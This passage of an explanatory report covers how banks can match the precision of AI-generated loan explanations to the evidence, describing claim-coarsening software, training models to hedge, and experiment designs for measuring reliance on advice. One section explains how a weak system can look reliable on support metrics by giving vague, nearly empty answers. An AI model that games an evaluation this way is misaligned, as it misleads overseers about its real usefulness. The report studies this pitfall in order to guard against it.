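A person can apply the rounding rule to a few sentences, but a bank that sends thousands of letters needs software to do it. Two methods from 2026 address the more general problem of language models making claims that are more specific than their evidence supports.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, edit a model's answer after the model has written it. Their method, compositional selective specificity, works as follows:

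1. A language model drafts an answer, and the software splits it into separate claims.
2. For each claim, the software writes a coarser version. If the evidence shows that two countries signed an agreement in Geneva but not when, the coarser version keeps Geneva and drops the year.
3. A scoring program rates how well the evidence supports each version.
4. The software keeps the original claim if its score is high enough. Otherwise, it tries the coarser version, and if that also scores too low, it deletes the claim.

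The thresholds in step 4 come from test cases with known answers. The software counts the unsupported claims that would get through at each setting, and allows only settings where the 95% upper limit for their share is below 10%. It then picks the most useful of those settings.

To measure usefulness, the researchers gave 1 point to a supported detailed claim, 0.6 to a supported coarse one, 0 to a deleted one and −1 to an unsupported one. They tested the method on 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 had written in response to 2,280 prompts:

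| Method | Share of claims supported | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited answer | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Refuse the whole answer when in doubt | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Use coarser versions, with fixed thresholds | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Use coarser versions, with tested thresholds | 98.7% | 0.913 |
| Perfect choice of version | 100% | 0.936 |

The method cut the number of unsupported claims from about 900 to about 150. Most of the gain came from deleting doubtful claims, and rewriting them more coarsely added only 0.011. The choice of thresholds mattered more, because the fixed ones were set so cautiously that they removed useful detail.

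A bank can use the same approach for attribution scores, and it doesn't need a language model to judge the evidence. The software uses the standard deviation from the reruns to choose whether to print "about 6 percentage points", "one of the larger factors", "raised the estimate" or nothing.

### Training a model to adjust its own precision

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained the model itself to give coarser answers when it is unsure. They asked each model questions such as "When was Einstein born?" 20 times. If the answers disagreed on the day but at least 16 gave the year 1879, the training answer became "1879". If the answers did not agree even on something coarser, it became "I don't know". For other facts, they trained each model on the most detailed correct answer it could pick out from 20 wrong ones.

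They scored answers by how much a correct one narrowed down the possibilities:

$$G = \frac{\log(\text{initial uncertainty}/\text{remaining uncertainty})}{\log(\text{initial uncertainty}/\text{smallest uncertainty})}$$

For dates, the initial uncertainty was 1,000 years and the smallest was one day. A correct day therefore scores 1, a correct year 0.54, a correct decade 0.36 and a correct century 0.18. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0.

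The test covered dates and places of birth and death. For comparison, the researchers also cut off each original model's answers at one fixed level, such as the year, choosing whichever level worked best on the test. These are the average scores for dates:

| Model | Original | Best fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
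| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Training improved all four models on dates, but for Gemma, the largest, cutting every date down to the year worked better than training. The same rounding raised Ministral's accuracy on dates from 38% to 75%, because many of its wrong dates had the right year. On places, training helped the three smaller models and made Gemma slightly worse.

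On three sets of questions from other areas, the trained models also gave coarser answers more often when the original model had been less confident. The effect ranged from small to very large depending on the model and the questions. On one of these sets, Gemma often replaced "I don't know" with a wrong answer, so the original Gemma did better overall.

Agreement among 20 answers shows only that the model is consistent. A model that has learned a false date will repeat it with confidence, and training will reinforce it. Self-reported importance scores have the same limit, so the bank still needs the replacement check even when the model's replies are consistent.

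### When vagueness hides a weak system

A vague statement is harder to get wrong, so a poor system can look reliable by being vague. Ellinger and Groh compared models' answers with generic ones, such as "an author" for a question about who wrote a book. They ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The generic answers won more often than they lost against every model, trained or not, although they contained almost no information.

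Huang and colleagues warn of the same misuse and recommend reporting both the share of supported claims and how much detail the system kept. Under their scoring, a system that replaced every claim with a coarse, correct one would have a perfect support rate but an average score of only 0.6, compared with 0.846 for the unedited answers.

A bank could make the same mistake. "Your debt ratio was one of several factors" is true of nearly every applicant, and no rerun would contradict it. The bank can check for this by counting how often its letters contain a number, a rank, a verbal category or only a direction. If most letters use "one of the larger factors", the scores are too noisy, and the bank should look for the cause before it sends more letters. If the noise comes from the SHAP calculation, more runs or a larger background sample would help. If it comes from retraining, the bank may need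 more data or a more stable model.

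## Testing the wording on readers

The rule for choosing digits depends only on how much a number varies, so it doesn't address whether readers make worse decisions with "43.4%" than with "about 40%". A bank can test that with its own experiment. The design below is for loan officers, who see the model's estimate before they decide.

### Six versions of one sentence

All readers see the same applications and the same estimates, such as "Estimated risk of default: 24%". Only the next sentence differs:

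| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| One decimal | "Her debt ratio accounts for 43.4% of this decision." |
| Rounded | "Her debt ratio accounts for about 40% of this decision." |
| Range | "Her debt ratio accounts for 40% to 47% of this decision." |
| Rank | "Her debt ratio is the largest factor in this decision." |
| No number | "Her debt ratio is a factor in this decision." |
| Filler | "The model used her application to reach this decision." |

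The sentences all have nine to eleven words and the same neutral tone, so length and style are unlikely to explain a difference between groups. Each reader sees one randomly chosen version for all applications, because someone who saw both "43.4%" and "about 40%" could guess the purpose of the test.

The filler sentence is true but uninformative. If readers follow the model as often after the filler as after "43.4%", the number has no effect beyond that of having some text there. Lukassen and colleagues used an explanation written for another case as their placebo, but that would work less well here because it could contradict the application on the screen.

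Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. "About 40%" differs from "43.4%" in its value and the word "about" as well as the missing decimal, so a group that reads "43%" is needed to isolate the effect of the decimal. A group that sees the estimate with no sentence after it would show the effect of adding any text at all.

### Deciding twice

For each application, the reader goes through three steps:

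1. Read the application, estimate the risk of default, and approve or refuse the loan.
2. See the model's estimate, its recommendation and one of the six sentences.
3. Estimate the risk and decide again.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) used this two-stage design with 400 people, who answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Without the first answer, given before the advice, the bank couldn't tell whether an officer followed the model or would have refused the loan anyway.

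Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this design may understate how much people rely on the model at work, because answering alone first makes them think harder. If the bank's officers normally see the estimate before deciding, the bank should also test a group that decides only once, after seeing the estimate.

Readers need a reason to answer carefully. Bo and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct answer, but they note that people could hedge by giving different answers at the two stages. Paying for only one of the two answers, chosen at random, removes the advantage of hedging.

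The model output must be wrong for some applications. Otherwise, any wording that made people follow the model more would look like an improvement, as in the wine experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, and the AI's advice was wrong for exactly a quarter of the cars.

The bank has to plant errors that a careful reader could find, because a borrower's later default doesn't by itself make an estimate of 24% wrong. For example, it could reuse the mix-up of monthly and annual income and show readers the applicant's payslip. Every version must contain the same errors. For the yes-or-no decision, the bank can ask several experienced officers to agree on the right answer in advance, much as Mishra and colleagues had three car experts judge each price.

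### What to record

The weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the advice that a reader moves, is unreliable when that distance is small. Suppose a reader first estimates 23%, sees the model's 24% and settles on 27%. The weight is 4, although the reader moved only 4 points. Bo and colleagues treated first answers within about 10% of the advice as agreement and left them out when counting how often people relied on the advice. The bank could leave out first estimates within 3 points of the model's. This doesn't bias the comparison much, because readers give their first estimate before they see the sentence.

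Weights outside 0 to 1 need a different rule. A negative weight means the reader moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means the reader went past it. One participant in the bean task changed an estimate from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues deleted weights below −5 or above 5. Deletion is riskier than leaving out small gaps, because readers give their final estimate after reading the sentence, so the wording may have affected it. Setting negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1 keeps every reader in the data, and the bank can report how many weights it changed.

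In the bean task, 79.7% of answers moved at least slightly toward the advice, 60.7% moved more than halfway and 32.7% adopted it almost completely. The bank should report the whole distribution, because an average does not show this mixture.

The formula works for only one source of advice. Officers may also ask a chatbot for a second opinion, and the bank would then have to estimate a separate weight for each source. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports a forecasting experiment with 69 people, in which participants who saw two AI recommendations still gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight.

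For the yes-or-no decision, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use two rates. Both count only cases in which the reader's first decision differed from the model's:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switched to the model's right answer}}{\text{all disagreements in which the model was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{kept own right answer}}{\text{all disagreements in which the model was wrong}}$$

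A good explanation raises both. If it raises the first and lowers the second, it has only made readers more obedient.

Overall accuracy can rise even when people get worse at rejecting wrong advice. Between the plainest and the most detailed display in the used-car experiment, the share of right decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. People followed right advice more often (77.4% instead of 67.8%), but they also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% instead of 43.8%). Accuracy rose this much because the AI was right three times out of four. Had it been right only half the time, the same behavior would have raised accuracy by 0.6 points.

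The test should also record how much readers say they trust the system and its numbers, using separate questions. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) asks people to rate, from 1 to 7, three statements each about the AI's predictions, its confidence scores and its overall capability. The bank could ask separately about the percentage in the sentence, the estimate and the system.

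To measure recall, the bank can copy the kidney cancer experiment and give a surprise memory test about ten minutes after the last application. Every group except the filler group can answer which factor the sentence named. Only the first three groups can recall a percentage, and the bank should score whether their answers are exactly right and whether they are roughly right.

A short numeracy test should come last. Putting it first could make readers pay unusual attention to numbers, while reading one sentence about a debt ratio is unlikely to change how well they do arithmetic.

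### Higher trust and worse decisions

Suppose the bank collects 1,000 decisions with each of two versions. The model is right in 750 cases and wrong in 250, and the readers' first decisions are right 60% of the time whether or not the model is. They therefore disagree with the model in 300 cases in which it is right and 150 in which it is wrong. These results are invented:

| | "about 40%" | "43.4%" |
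|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Switched to the model's answer when it was right | 150 of 300 (50%) | 156 of 300 (52%) |
| Switched to the model's answer when it was wrong | 60 of 150 (40%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Right final decisions | 690 of 1,000 | 666 of 1,000 |

Readers who see "43.4%" trust the model more and follow it more often, but nearly all of the increase in following comes from cases where the model is wrong. Relative self-reliance falls from 60% to 40%, and the bank ends up with 24 more wrong decisions per 1,000.

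The wording "43.4%" would have looked better than "about 40%" in a trust survey alone. It would also have looked better in a test that included only correct model outputs, because readers of "43.4%" make 606 right decisions in the 750 cases where the model is right, and readers of "about 40%" make 600.

### How many readers

To compare the averages of two groups, the number of readers in each group should be about

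$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

| Difference in standard deviations | Readers per group |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 100 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.13 | about 930 |

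A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is about 10 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. The last row shows the gap in believability between zero and three decimals in the kidney cancer experiment, so the effect of a single decimal may well be too small for 390 readers per group to detect.

At 390 readers per group, the six versions need 2,340 readers, and the two extra groups raise the total to 3,120. If the bank compares each of the other five versions with "43.4%" and divides the 5% threshold by five to limit false alarms, it needs about 580 readers per group instead of 390.

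Adding readers helps more than giving each reader more applications, because the same reader's decisions are correlated. If 390 readers each judge four applications and the correlation between one reader's decisions is 0.3, the 1,560 decisions provide about as much information as 820 independent ones.

The rates for wrong advice count only disagreements, so measuring them takes extra readers. If each reader sees two wrong outputs and has a 60% chance of disagreeing with each, 16% of readers never disagree. The bank would have to recruit about 460 readers per group to get 390 who disagree at least once.

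Testing whether numeracy changes the effect means splitting each group in half by numeracy and comparing the two effects. This doubles the standard error, so detecting a difference of 0.2 between the effects takes four times as many readers as detecting an overall effect of that size, or nearly 1,600 per group.

A small test can still set an upper limit on an effect. Mishra and colleagues had 60 people per group, enough to detect a difference in accuracy of about 6 percentage points between two groups, and they treat smaller observed differences as unresolved, not as absent. The bank should choose its main outcome, its sample size and its rules for leaving out data before the first reader takes part.

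### Language models as stand-in readers

Recruiting 3,120 readers is expensive, so a bank may want to have a language model play the loan officer instead. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well this works. In the largest comparison it covers, with 156 published studies, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If the decimal makes no difference to loan officers, a test on simulated ones could easily find a difference anyway.

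Models also tend to overestimate the size of effects, and their answers vary less than people's. Suppose two versions differ by 0.1 points on a trust scale, with a standard deviation of 1.25 among people but 0.4 among stand-ins. The difference is 0.08 standard deviations for people and 0.25 for stand-ins. A bank that based its sample size on the stand-ins' answers would recruit about 250 readers per group when it needed about 2,450.

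*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on explanations. It used 14 models as participants in adapted versions of five human studies and checked whether they ranked the explanations in the same order as people did. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The average correlation was 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. In the study on improving a model's accuracy, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of −0.5.

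Kenny and colleagues compare the models to thermometers that are both wrong but can still show which of two rooms is warmer. The order is safe if

$$|\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2| < |\mu_1 - \mu_2|$$

where the μs are people's average responses to the two versions and the εs are the model's errors on them. The gap on the right is large for very different explanations, such as a chart and a story. For "43.4%" and "43%" it is probably tiny, so even a small difference between the errors can reverse the order.

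Models standing in for readers have done worse at matching how often people rely on an AI. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared models with published results from 50 people who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. On college mathematics, people relied on confidently worded answers 90.1% of the time and on hesitantly worded ones 14.6% of the time. Phi-3.5-mini relied on them 94.8% and 83.3% of the time, so the wording affected it much less. The best of the larger models was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. All the models tested were older open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and frontier models may do better.

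Even random assignment can fail when models stand in for readers. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun et al., 2026) shows that a model fills in unstated details about the person it plays, and that those details can depend on the version it sees. For example, a model playing a "30-year-old man" may make him a serious athlete if the health coach uses technical language. In the loan test, a model that reads "43.4%" might play a more analytical officer than one that reads "about 40%", and the difference in their decisions would then come from the change in officer rather than the digits.

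The researchers suggest asking the stand-ins about traits that the version can't change, such as age or education. If 30% of one group and 20% of the other report a degree in finance, the groups are not comparable. Specifying the relevant traits in the prompt reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it.

Models can't stand in for human readers on some outcomes. For example, a model can't take a fair recall test while the sentence is still in its prompt. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models matched people's ratings of broad qualities but were less reliable at checking numbers, a central part of this test.

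Simulated respondents are better suited to preparing the experiment. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes reading their reasoning to see whether they understand a question as its writer intended. A bank could find out this way that its question about "the percentage" is ambiguous because the screen shows two. It should try several models and prompts, since *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated answers also depend on the persona, the phrasing, the order of the options and the response format.

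Hullman and colleagues also describe a way to combine people and models. Suppose 400 people and 400 stand-ins do the same task, and the stand-ins' trust ratings average 0.3 points higher than the people's. The bank can then run thousands more stand-ins and subtract 0.3 from their average. This corrects the bias if the 400 people are a fair sample of the officers, but it saves little money unless the stand-ins' answers correlate closely with people's. The bank has to estimate a separate correction for each version, because the error may depend on the wording.

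### Common faults in tests of wording

Many tests never check what readers think the number means. An officer might take "43.4%" as the applicant's chance of default, or as the share of similar applicants whom the bank refuses. After the last decision, the bank should ask what the 43.4% is a percentage of and offer these interpretations as options. It should keep readers who choose a wrong one in the data, because misunderstanding is one of the effects under test and may be more common with some versions than others. Before showing any version, the bank can also check that people understand the task itself and exclude those who fail. Mishra and colleagues excluded 12 people who twice failed such a check.

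Another common fault is measuring only trust. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but they made similar donation decisions whether they had AI advice, human advice or none. Chen and colleagues found that gig drivers' trust scores had no significant effect on whether they kept using the tool.

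Tests also often change the length or tone of the text along with the digits. In the bean task, Bo and colleagues added one sentence reminding people to verify the advice, and this alone significantly lowered the weight of advice. If a bank compared "43.4%" with "about 40%, but please check this against the file", people shown the second version would probably rely on the model less, and the bank could not tell whether the rounding or the reminder was responsible.
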